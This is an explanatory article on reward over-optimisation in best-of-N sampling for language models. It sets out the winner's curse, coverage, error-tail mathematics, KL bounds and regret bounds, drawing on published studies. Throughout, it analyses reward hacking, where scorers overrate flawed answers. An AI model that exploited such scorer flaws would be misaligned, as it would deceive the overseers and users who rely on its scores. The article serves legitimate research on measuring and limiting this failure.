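# Reward over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling, and what iterative feedback changes

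## What best-of-N sampling does and how it can go wrong

Best-of-N sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model answers the same prompt N times, a scoring program gives each answer a number, and the user gets the answer with the highest number. For example, if someone wants a two-sentence summary of a long email thread, the model writes 16 summaries, the scorer rates them all, and the user sees only the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole procedure in five lines.

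No program directly measures how good a summary is, so the score is only an estimate, and sometimes a bad one. The highest-scoring summary out of a handful is usually better than a random pick, but when there are thousands of candidates, the highest score may well be a mistake. Adding candidates can never lower the highest score, so the measured results keep improving, while the actual quality of the chosen summary may improve, stall or get worse.

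### The generator and the scorer

The *base model* generates the N answers. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a weighted list of options. The *sampling temperature* controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so sixteen draws would give more or less the same summary, leaving nothing to choose between.

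Raising the temperature can make individual answers less accurate. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested a small open model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Before further training, the model got 42.3% right at temperature 0 and 21.4% at temperature 1. A best-of-N system that samples at temperature 1 therefore starts from much worse single answers, and the first part of its gain only makes up for that lost accuracy.

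The *true reward* is the quality the user wants, such as the correctness of an answer or whether an informed reader would approve of a summary. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect score the system uses in its place to choose among candidates. A *verifier* is anything that scores candidates, such as a suite of software tests, a program that compares a number with the answer key, or a second language model instructed to grade.

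A *reward model* is a verifier that developers train, usually on human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then fits a scoring function *r* so that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

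If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts that people will prefer A half the time. The prediction rises to about 73% if A scores one point higher and about 88% if it scores two points higher. Adding ten to every score changes none of these percentages, so a score of 7.3 has no meaning on its own. The scores also depend on which answers the annotators compared, so they may be less reliable for the unusual answers that best-of-N tends to select when N is large.

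The method entered language-model work in 2020 and 2021. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) credits Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) and Nakano and colleagues (2021). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues published *Training verifiers to solve math word problems*, which newer work on selection, such as *Best-of-Evidence* (2026), still cites. In 2022, Gao and colleagues systematically measured how quality declines under too much selection.

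### Why people use it

Best-of-N needs no training and no access to the model's internals. Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Role of Feedback in Test-Time Scaling of Agentic AI Workflows* that this makes it usable with closed models that a company sells through a programming interface. The draws don't depend on each other, so they can all run at once, and the user waits little longer than for a single answer. But generating sixteen answers costs sixteen times as much as generating one, and scoring them adds to the cost.

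AI laboratories use best-of-N sampling in some of the results they report. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with single attempts and 82.0% with "high compute". For the second figure, the company ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. Anyone comparing two models needs to check which kind of figure each company reported.

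### What happens as N grows

Khalaf and colleagues explain the danger with the winner's curse, an idea from the study of auctions. Every bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins but is usually too high. Best-of-N sampling similarly picks the answer with the highest score. An answer can score highest because it is good or because an error happened to raise its score, and a very large error becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

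With N = 100, the selected answer typically comes from around the top 1% of the base model's answers as ranked by the scorer; with N = 1,000, it comes from around the top 0.1%. Whether raising N improves the result depends on how good the answers in that smaller top group actually are. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) bases its analysis on this extreme end of the scores.

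If the thinner slice is always better, true reward rises steadily with N. *SWE-World* (2026) shows this pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where its verifier raised the success rate from 55.0% with one attempt to 68.2% with eight, improving at every step. The curve doesn't show what would happen with far more attempts, such as 800. Two older verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight attempts. Their curves hit an early *plateau*, where further samples no longer raise the true reward.

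People worry most about the case where the true reward rises with N and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. This is *over-optimisation*, which many papers call reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-N as both widely used and vulnerable to it. *From Curiosity to Caution* plots the pattern on GSM8K, where the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rises and then falls as N increases. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation beyond text, in models that control robots.

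True reward can also fall from the first extra draw. If the email summariser's scorer gives higher marks to longer text but the reader wants brevity, choosing the better-scoring of two summaries is already worse than taking one at random. Khalaf and colleagues also list a possible case where true reward falls before it rises.

### Two reasons for a plateau

If the curve of answer quality against N is flat, the scorer may be failing to pick out better answers among the samples, or the base model may not have produced any. Telling these apart requires a further measurement, *coverage*, which is the probability the base model gives to good answers. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers estimate coverage by counting how often at least one of the N samples is correct.

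Hou separated the two cleanly by drawing 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K questions from the same small model, then changing only the method of choosing from that fixed set. In some runs, the answer checker had a set probability of flipping each verdict between right and wrong. In another, it checked only whether the answer had the required format.

| Way of choosing among the same 32 answers | Questions right |
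|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| Format check only | 21.3% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| No selection | 20.9% |

The perfect checker scores 77.2% because that is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples. For the remaining 23%, the base model produced no correct answer, so no scorer could have helped. Any shortfall below 77.2% is due to the scorer. The format check shows that a scorer can measure a real property of each answer and still be no use for finding correct ones.

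Drawing more samples can't make up for the checker's 10% error rate. Suppose the model gets a question right one time in five. Out of 100 samples, 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and the checker passes 18 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. Picking at random among the 26 that pass gives a right answer 69% of the time. With a million samples the proportions are the same, so accuracy stays at 69% even though there are many more right answers to pick from. On a harder question, which the model gets right one time in 50, accuracy with the same checker levels off at about 16%.

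Both causes are usually present in real systems. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tests AI agents on long, difficult web searches. A single answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 9.3% of the time. With 16 answers per question, at least one was right for 38.3% of the questions, but choosing the answer in which the model expressed the highest confidence gave a right answer for only 24.6%. So the base model produced no right answer to most of the questions, and the scorer picked a wrong answer for over a third of the rest.

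Sometimes the scorer can't separate two candidates. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They pooled attempts from the benchmark's whole leaderboard and found a successful one for 98.9% of the tasks, though this pool mixes many models and so overstates what any single base model covers. Yet an ordinary language-model judge gave both candidates the same score in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduced the ties by averaging all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of following the usual practice of keeping only the most likely grade.

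Both causes also appear in NVIDIA's entry to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). The system wrote and revised proofs, and when several finalists remained, it submitted the one with the highest average score across 48 model judgments. It scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff.

In development tests on 30 other problems, doubling one model's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total from 135 points to 139, out of a possible 210. Using about the same amount of computing for 64 attempts from a differently trained version of the model raised it to 159. The same verifier ranked the proofs each time, so the difference came from the generators. The differently trained version could solve some problems that the first model couldn't, even with twice as many attempts.

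The scorer failed on Problems 3 and 6 of the competition itself. NVIDIA's verifiers and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic both gave the entry about 32 points, but official graders gave the proofs of those two problems one point each. Averaging more judgments helps when the errors are random, like Hou's flipped verdicts, but does little when all the judges make the same mistake. After the deadline, the researchers let the search continue for hours. It found a better proof of Problem 6, which human mathematicians unofficially marked at 4 out of 7, but nothing better for Problem 3.

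### Three things called feedback

In plain best-of-N, the first fifteen summaries have no effect on how the sixteenth is written. Many proposed improvements use *iterative feedback*, a term that covers at least three different things.

Iterative feedback most often means showing the generator its earlier attempts while the scorer stays fixed. In Iterative Agent Decoding (IAD), the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, each new prompt contains the best and worst attempts so far, with an instruction to improve on the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. The verifier keeps the better of the new attempt and the current best, and the cycle repeats. NVIDIA's proof search did something similar with written critiques. This changes which answers are likely to appear, so it can improve performance that has levelled off because of the base model, but it doesn't correct the scorer's errors. If the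 scorer overrates some kind of answer, each round can push the generator further towards it.

Stiennon and colleagues described a repeatable loop for updating the scorer. People compare outputs from the current model, a reward model learns from those comparisons, and the language model trains against the new scores. Fresh comparisons can correct errors that the last round of optimisation exposed. Collecting them takes human time, though, and a better scorer alone won't add a correct answer to a set of samples that lacks one.

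Finally, a system can keep the generator and scorer fixed and adapt the number of draws or the selection rule. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a version that stops sampling once a confidence condition is met. Soft best-of-N chooses at random among the candidates, with better odds for higher scores, so that a single inflated score doesn't determine the choice. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm searches for the N at which true reward peaks. Methods of this kind can save money and can stop sampling before true reward starts to fall, but they can't return an answer that the base model never produced. HedgeTune also needs tuning examples with known true rewards, which are easy to get for arithmetic and much harder to get for email summaries.

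## Mathematical analysis: when more samples help, stall or harm

Suppose 80% of a model's answers to a maths question are wrong and get low scores, 19.9% are right and score higher, and 0.1% are wrong but score highest, perhaps because the scorer overrates their formatting. This scorer is excellent by ordinary standards, since it ranks the right answer higher 99.9% of the time when shown one right and one wrong answer.

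Best-of-N returns a right answer if none of the N draws is overrated and at least one is right. The chance of drawing no overrated answer is $0.999^N$. That includes the cases where all N draws are low-scoring wrong answers, which have probability $0.8^N$. Subtracting them gives the chance that the selected answer is right:

$$V(N) = 0.999^N - 0.8^N$$

| N | Selected answer is right | Selected answer is overrated |
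|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The first few draws help because they make it likely that the samples include a right answer. After about 24 draws that is nearly certain, and each further draw mostly adds another chance of including an overrated answer. The decline comes from the scorer rather than the base model, since a set of 1,000 samples contains about 199 right answers but the top-scoring answer is usually a wrong one.

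### Quality at each rank

The same calculation works for any scorer. Let *u* be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, when all the answers the model might give to a prompt are ranked by score. An answer at *u* = 0.99 outscores 99% of what the model produces. Let *Q(u)* be the average true reward of answers at position *u*. In the example, *Q(u)* is 0 for *u* up to 0.8, 1 from 0.8 to 0.999, and 0 above 0.999.

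A random answer is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws lies below position *u* only if all N draws do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's position, $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging *Q* over that density gives the average true reward of the selected answer:

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Integrating from 0.8 to 0.999 recovers the formula for the example. Khalaf and colleagues use this formula, and *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds most of its analysis on it. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a version for tied scores, which treats each group of tied answers as a single step in the ranking.

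The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, not their values. Doubling every score, or squeezing them all into a narrower range without creating ties, leaves the selected answer unchanged. The margin by which overrated answers beat the right ones also doesn't matter, whether it is a hundredth of a point or a thousand points.

A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current best. Gui and colleagues express the value of going from N samples to N + 1 as

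$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

where *dQ(u)* is the rise or fall in quality at position *u*. The weight $u^N(1-u)$ is the chance that the first N draws all fall below *u* and the next one lands above it. This weight is largest at *u* = N/(N + 1), or roughly 1 − 1/N. So the 101st sample mainly depends on how quality changes around the 99th percentile of scores, and the 1,001st on how it changes around the 99.9th.

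In the example, quality rises by 1 at position 0.8 and falls by 1 at position 0.999, so the next sample changes expected quality by $0.2 \times 0.8^N - 0.001 \times 0.999^N$. This change is about +0.02 at N = 10 and negative from N = 24 onwards. The peak of the weight doesn't reach position 0.999 until about N = 1,000, but the decline starts much earlier because, by N = 24, earlier samples have already achieved nearly all the possible gain, and even a small added risk outweighs what is left.

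If *Q* never falls as the score rises, every contribution to the integral is zero or positive, so *V* can't fall as N grows. Gui and colleagues also prove that *V* can't change direction more times than *Q*, and that if *Q* is falling at the top of the ranking, *V* must eventually fall too. As N grows, *V* approaches the quality of the highest-scoring answers, however good the rest of the ranking is.

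### Pass-or-fail checkers

Some systems use a checker that only passes or fails each answer, and then choose at random among those that pass. Let *a* be the chance that a sample is both right and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a right answer is

$$V(N) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

counting it as a failure if nothing passes. This curve rises to a ceiling of *a/s* and never turns down. For the earlier checker that flips 10% of its verdicts, on a question the model gets right one time in five, *a* is 0.18 and *s* is 0.26, which gives the same 69% ceiling as before. Ten samples already reach 66%.

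Unlike in top-score selection, the ceiling here depends on the average accuracy of all accepted answers. A small group of badly overrated answers can do only limited damage, because all accepted answers are equally likely to be chosen. But the system also gains nothing from a scorer that is especially accurate among the highest-scoring answers.

Asking the checker several times and taking a majority vote can raise or lower the ceiling. Suppose a language-model judge accepts right answers 90% of the time, the most persuasive tenth of wrong answers 80% of the time, and other wrong answers never. For the same question, a single verdict gives a ceiling of 74%. A majority vote over very many verdicts accepts every right answer but also every persuasive wrong one, which lowers the ceiling to 71%. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling whenever it multiplies false acceptances by a larger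 factor than true acceptances. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The possible shapes of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues predict the shape of the best-of-N curve from how quality changes at the two ends of the score range.

| As the score rises among the lowest-scoring answers, quality | As the score rises among the highest-scoring answers, quality | True reward as N grows |
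|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | improves throughout |
| rises | falls | improves, then gets worse |
| falls | rises | gets worse, then improves |
| falls | falls | gets worse throughout |

Their theorem that the curve turns at most once for any true reward with an upper and lower limit is too strong. A counterexample is a quality of 0 for the bottom half of the ranking, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. The formula for *V* then gives 0.49 at N = 1, 0.93 at N = 6, 0.06 at N = 500 and 0.99 at N = 50,000. The curve turns twice, which is consistent with Gui and colleagues' result because *Q* also turns twice.

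Averages over many prompts can easily have this kind of shape. If easy questions do best at a small N and hard ones at a large N, the average curve may have two peaks. HedgeTune, which searches for a single peak, could settle on the wrong one.

The table can also mislead when quality turns only once. Suppose quality rises across the bottom 10% of the ranking and falls steadily across the other 90%. The formula puts the peak at about N = 0.7, below the minimum of one sample, so extra samples only lower average quality, even though the second row predicts improvement followed by decline. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and back to 0, the average is 0.5 for a single sample and 0.37 for the better-scoring of two. The slopes at the two ends are a useful first check, but finding the best N requires the whole of *Q*.

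### How rare the scorer's large errors are

A common way to study why *Q* falls is to treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus a random error. In the simplest version, the error is independent of the true reward, so good and bad answers are equally likely to be overrated by any given amount. Whether *Q* falls then depends on the *error tail*, meaning how often very large errors occur.

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model is right 20% of the time. An answer that scores 10 is either a right answer overrated by 9 or a wrong one overrated by 10. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions of unit scale.

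| Distribution of errors | Score 5 | Score 10 | Score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (the bell curve) | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom (heavy tails) | 35% | 27% | 21% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a right answer is by far the better explanation of a high score. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times rarer, however large the error is, so a score of 100 is no better evidence of a right answer than a score of 5. With heavy tails, an error of 100 is only 4% rarer than an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a right answer, and the chance that the answer is right falls back towards 20%.

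Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any true reward *R* with an upper and lower limit. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the error's probability density eventually decays, so that a density shrinking like $e^{-2t}$ has $\lambda = 2$. As N grows, the average true reward of the selected answer approaches

$$\frac{E[R\, e^{\lambda R}]}{E[e^{\lambda R}]}$$

This is the base model's average, with extra weight on better answers. For Gaussian errors the decay keeps speeding up, so $\lambda$ is infinite and the average approaches the best reward available. For Laplace errors $\lambda$ is positive and finite, and the curve levels off at the 40% shown in the table. For heavy tails $\lambda$ is zero, so the extra weight disappears and the result returns to the average of a random draw. If some moderate N did better than random, the curve must have risen and then fallen.

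The Laplace plateau comes entirely from the scorer. Nearly every set of 100 samples would contain right answers, yet accuracy stays near 40%.

With Gaussian errors, results keep improving as N grows, but when the true reward varies continuously, halving the remaining gap to the best possible answer eventually requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 samples to 100 million. With heavy-tailed errors, extra samples can start to do harm at a much smaller N. When half the answers are right, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best N is 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for Student's *t* errors with 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, respectively. Tripling the size of all the errors barely changes the best N, but it lowers the peak performance.

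Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove related results for a true reward with no upper limit. They study how the average true reward of all answers scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true reward, that average returns to the average of a random draw. If the errors have light enough tails, the average grows without limit.

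Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when optimising the measure further is useless and strong when it does harm. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which occurs.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because the errors couldn't be observed directly. If the errors were also independent of quality, over-optimisation shouldn't occur, yet Gao and colleagues had already measured it with learned reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation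 is that the errors aren't independent of quality.

### Larger errors on bad answers

A scorer may well be less reliable on bad answers than on good ones. Correct solutions to a maths problem are often similar, while wrong ones can contain many different errors, including some that were not in the scorer's training data.

Suppose the same model is right 20% of the time and the errors are all Gaussian, but with a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. An answer that scores 1 then has a 36% chance of being right. The chance falls to 33% at a score of 2, 17% at 3 and only 4% at 4. A score of 4 requires an error of three standard deviations for a right answer but only two for a wrong one. The highest scores therefore go almost entirely to wrong answers, even though right answers score higher on average.

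Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are Gaussian but unequal in size, best-of-N ends up selecting answers from whichever quality level has the largest errors. If that level is below average, a large N is worse than picking at random. If it is the top level, large errors do no lasting harm. They conclude that extreme scores depend first on how heavy the tails of the errors are, then on the size of the errors, and only then on the true reward.

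*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses another case with the same outcome, in which the error is exponentially distributed and its typical size grows as the true reward shrinks. Selecting for a high measured value then drives the true reward to zero, while the error grows without limit.

Quality can also plateau when the size of the scorer's errors depends on true quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact for answers outside the range −1 to 1 but makes Gaussian errors with standard deviation 2 within it. The errors average zero at every quality level, but an extreme score still nearly always belongs to a middling answer with a large error, because answers good enough to earn that score without error are even rarer. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0,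 but it is 1, because better middling answers need smaller errors to reach the same score. With either limit, more samples eventually stop helping, whereas Gaussian errors independent of quality would let quality rise indefinitely.

The average size of a scorer's errors is a poor guide to how it will behave at large N. It is more useful to compare right and wrong answers at the top of the score range. For right-or-wrong tasks, Gui and colleagues show that the odds of a top-scoring answer being right equal the base model's odds of being right multiplied by the ratio of that score's frequency among right answers to its frequency among wrong ones. Estimating this ratio requires checking whether the top-scoring answers are actually right.

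### A simulation of 162 settings

Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N to see which of these effects appear at practical numbers of samples. They combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and true reward, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They recorded a fall only when the drop from the peak to N = 512 was statistically clear.

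| Distribution of true reward | Clear fall | Plateau or unclear | Highest at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 24 | 10 | 20 |
| Right or wrong | 28 | 19 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 6 | 31 |

The uniform distribution fits the theorem's assumptions, and its results follow the predicted pattern. True reward kept rising at all six correlations when errors were Gaussian, and never clearly fell when they were Laplace. It fell at every correlation when errors followed a Student's *t* distribution with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom.

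Student's *t* errors with 30 degrees of freedom show the limits of such a test. By the theorem, true reward must eventually return to the random average, but in the simulation it was still rising at N = 512. When the tails are only slightly heavy, the return is so slow that few users would sample enough to see it.

A scorer that was more accurate overall delayed the fall in true reward but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, true reward peaked at N = 12 when the scorer's correlation with it was 0.5, and at N = 32 when the correlation was 0.95. The drop from the peak shrank from 0.50 to 0.30, on a true-reward scale running from about −1.73 to 1.73.

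Another 12 settings used Gaussian errors of unequal size. In the six where errors were larger on good answers, true reward was highest at N = 512. In four of the six where errors were larger on bad answers, true reward peaked earlier, at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32, and then fell. The largest drop was 1.94. True reward can't exceed 1.73, so in that case it must have ended below 0, the average for a random draw. In one of the four cases where true reward fell, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

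The researchers chose the error distributions themselves, so the simulation checks the mathematics but can't show which errors real reward models make. When they later tested real reward models, they found that clear failures were rare.

### Why a rising curve can't be extended

Measuring a rise in true reward throughout the range up to N = 1,000 does not justify expecting 10,000 samples to do better still. Suppose two scorers produce the same quality at every rank except in the top fraction $\delta$ of the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that, if true reward runs from 0 to 1, the two best-of-N curves differ by at most $N\delta$.

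If overrated answers in the opening example were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the selected answer would be right 99.9% of the time at N = 1,000, and almost no experiment could distinguish the scorer from a flawless one. At N = 1,000,000, the selected answer would be right 37% of the time.

A curve measured up to some N therefore can't rule out a later fall. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise Gaussian ones eventually brings the average back to that of a random draw. Halving that share doubles the range of N over which the problem is guaranteed to stay hidden. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) studies how a verifier's rates of true and false acceptance change with its passing mark, and similarly proves that results at low computing budgets generally can't predict results at high ones.

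Within the measured range, the same bound limits the harm from a one-in-a-million flaw to at most a tenth of a percentage point at N = 1,000, so anyone who never draws more than 1,000 samples can ignore the flaw.

Measuring the curve within that range also takes fairly little work. If K answers to a prompt have been scored, checked and sorted from lowest score to highest, the chance that the *j*th answer has the highest score in a random selection of N is $\binom{j-1}{N-1}/\binom{K}{N}$. Weighting each answer's true reward by that chance and adding the results gives the average true reward for every N up to K, with no further sampling. It is safe to stop at the first N where the next sample no longer helps if the curve has a single peak, but if it has several, the average may rise again later.

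### Distance from the base model

Researchers often describe how strongly a method optimises by its *KL divergence* from the base model. This measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the original one, in units called nats. To calculate it, take the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, and average the natural logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers. For best-of-N the ratio at position *u* is $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ for the winner is −1/N, which gives

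$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula gives 2.22 nats for N = 24 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, as with long texts. If the model in the opening example could write only three distinct answers, one in each group, the true divergence at N = 24 would be 1.59 nats.

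A small KL divergence from the base model doesn't guarantee a good result, although developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise divergence in the hope that scores stay reliable close to the base model. If 10% of answers in the opening example were overrated instead of 0.1%, with 19.9% still right, the bound on the divergence at N = 24 would still be 2.22 nats, but the selected answer would be right only 8% of the time instead of 97%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that a small shift can concentrate on answers that exploit a flaw in the scorer, if the base model already produces them fairly often, while a larger shift may lead to answers that are scored accurately.

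Kwa and colleagues prove a more extreme result for heavy-tailed scores. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is $1/t^3$, so that one answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A model that gave such answers one time in a thousand would raise its average score by about 15 points. Its divergence from the base model would be only about 0.02 nats, less than a hundredth of the bound for best-of-24. Using ever rarer and higher-scoring answers can raise the average score without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. The model's true quality would hardly change, since almost all of its answers would be the same as before, and the apparent improvement would be due entirely to error in the scores.

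The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for text that Starling 7B-alpha scores unusually highly, and found nothing so easy to exploit. A model that produced the text they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its base and gain only about 0.02 points of average score.

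## Mathematical analysis: the best any selection rule can do

After drawing and scoring N answers, a system can return any of them, not just the top scorer. It could pick at random among the best few, or discount scores that look too good. But every selection rule is limited in two ways. It can only return an answer the base model generated, and its only information about the quality of an answer comes from the scorer.

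Even with a perfect scorer, the generator limits how good the selected answer can be. If the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve, the best of 100 answers is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 better. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations on this average gain for the best of $N$ answers.

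The scorer's limit is harder to determine because it depends on where the errors fall. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse the worst case. They find a loss that no selection rule can avoid, prove that best-of-N can lose much more, and design a rule that avoids this extra loss. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block replied that best-of-N is about as good as any rule can be under a different measure of success. Block co-wrote both papers.

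### Regret and the coverage coefficient

In Huang and colleagues' setting, a selection rule can draw any number of answers to a prompt. It can use each answer's score and the probability that the base model gives to that answer, but not the true reward. For simplicity, assume that the score and the true reward both run from 0 to 1.

The scorer's error is $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the average squared difference between proxy reward and true reward over the base model's ordinary answers. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 can mean that every score is off by 0.1, or that one score in 100 is off by a full point and the rest are exact. Best-of-N would behave very differently with these two scorers.

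*Regret* is the shortfall in average true reward against a chosen target, which is an imaginary better model, such as one that gives only right answers. A target is harder to match if it favours answers that the base model rarely writes. The *coverage coefficient* C measures how much harder. If the base model gives answer *y* with probability *p(y)* and the target gives it with probability *q(y)*, then

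$$C = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

C is the average, over the target's answers, of how many times likelier the target is to give an answer than the base model is. If the target is the base model restricted to its right answers, C is 1 divided by the base model's chance of being right. C is then 2 for a base model that is right half the time and 50 for one that is right one time in 50, so a high C means the base model covers the target's answers poorly.

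### A loss that no rule can avoid

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is some combination of scorer, true reward and target for which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For example, suppose 1% of a model's answers belong to group A, 1% belong to group B, and the other 98% are worthless and correctly score 0. The scorer gives both groups 0.5, but one is worth 0.85 and the other 0.15, and nothing in the scores or probabilities shows which is which. However a rule divides its choices between the groups, it averages at most 0.5 in at least one of the two cases (A is better or B is better). A target that always picks the better group gets 0.85.

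The unavoidable loss is therefore 0.35, even though $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05. $\varepsilon$ is small because the errors affect just 2% of answers. C is 100 because the target makes its answers 100 times more likely than the base model does. Drawing a million samples wouldn't reduce this loss. It shrinks only if the scorer improves or the base model writes good answers more often. Halving $\varepsilon$ or cutting C to a quarter of its value halves the bound.

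These results assume the worst arrangement of the scorer's errors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a scorer's accuracy and that their bounds may be conservative.

### What best-of-N can guarantee

For best-of-N, the same researchers prove that the regret is at most about

$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constant factors, once N is large enough compared with C. The first term covers the risk that the N samples contain nothing as good as the target's answers, and it shrinks as N grows. The second covers the risk that the winner owes its place to a scoring error, and it grows. With C = 2 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the formula gives:

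| N | Nothing good enough among the samples | Scoring errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 240 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The total is lowest near N = 240. At N = 10,000 it covers the whole range of rewards, so the guarantee is worthless. These numbers leave out constants, so only the overall pattern, in which the total falls and then rises as N grows, is meaningful.

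The square root of N arises because best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. An error that affects one answer in a million therefore has little effect on best-of-100. A fixed amount of error does the most harm when it is concentrated on about one answer in N. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the worst scorer for N = 100 overrates 1% of answers by 0.1, while the worst scorer for N = 10,000 overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point. Each row of the table therefore describes a different bad scorer. The scorer with the one-in-10,000 flaw would cause a loss of only about 0.01 in best-of-100.

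In best-of-N sampling, N sets how thoroughly the system searches for good answers, and limiting N is the only safeguard against the scorer's errors. A user therefore can't search more thoroughly without more exposure to those errors.

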